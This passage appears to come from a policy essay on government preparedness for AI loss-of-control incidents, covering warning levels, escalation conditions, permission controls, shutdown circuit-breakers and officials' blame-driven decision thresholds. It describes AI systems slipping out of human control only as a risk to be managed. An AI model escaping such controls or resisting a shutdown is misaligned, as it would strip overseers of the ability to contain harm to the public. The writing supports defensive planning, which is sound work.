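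They also propose warning levels from 0 to 5, ranging from no signs of trouble to a fundamental failure of control. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 4 covers widespread incidents with measurable harm. The levels describe what people have observed, so a government would still have to assign a probability to each level and an action to each probability. Otherwise officials would have to decide under pressure whether level 3 is bad enough to wake a minister, and the personal blame they risk would again influence their decision.

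Gomez and colleagues give three conditions for escalating before any harm has occurred. The time to intervene must be short, the probability of severe and irreversible harm must be high, and no single organisation can see both the risk and the resulting harm. The probability condition is too strict for steps that take little effort, such as a simple notification, which can be worthwhile at a probability of 0.1% if it might avert a catastrophe.

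Several proposals would change the costs in the formula. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and Ortega (2025) distinguish degrees of loss of control and recommend managing where an AI system operates, what resources it can reach and what it is permitted to do. These controls give officials options between calling a meeting and suspending a model. If narrowing a model's permissions cost $50 million and averted half of the $10 billion loss, it would be justified at a 1% probability of that loss. A regulator who would not dare suspend the model at 20% might be willing to narrow its permissions.

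Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, comes nearest to addressing the decision-maker's own costs. He recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidental failures, like those that halt stock trading, and says governments could set them up now at relatively low political cost. He also expects leaders to authorise shutdowns more readily if they know that hospitals, food supplies and power systems can cope. With a circuit-breaker, nobody has to take the blame for ordering a shutdown at the time, but somebody still chooses the level at which it trips and may set it too high for fear of blame. Better preparation reduces the cost of a shutdown to society as well as to the leader. If it cut the cost of suspending a model from $2 billion to $500 million, the optimal threshold would fall from 20% to 5%. A leader whose own threshold fell only slightly would then be further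 from the optimum than before, even though the country was safer.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. Mengesha and colleagues also say they deliberately left triggers out of their method. They warn that disagreement over thresholds can block action, and that commercial pressure to keep up with rivals tends to undermine companies' voluntary restraint. Both warnings concern incentives, and neither includes a figure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* describes the risks as increasingly plausible and still unaddressed, and it also focuses on response protocols.

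No one in this group of planners estimates R_P for the people who would have to act. The planners focus on what a government should be able to do, and largely assume that officials will do it once the evidence is good enough. Estimating R_P would not be expensive, because RAND already runs simulated emergencies with officials. It could ask each of them privately, before discussion begins, at what probability they would call the president and at what probability they think the public would want them to.
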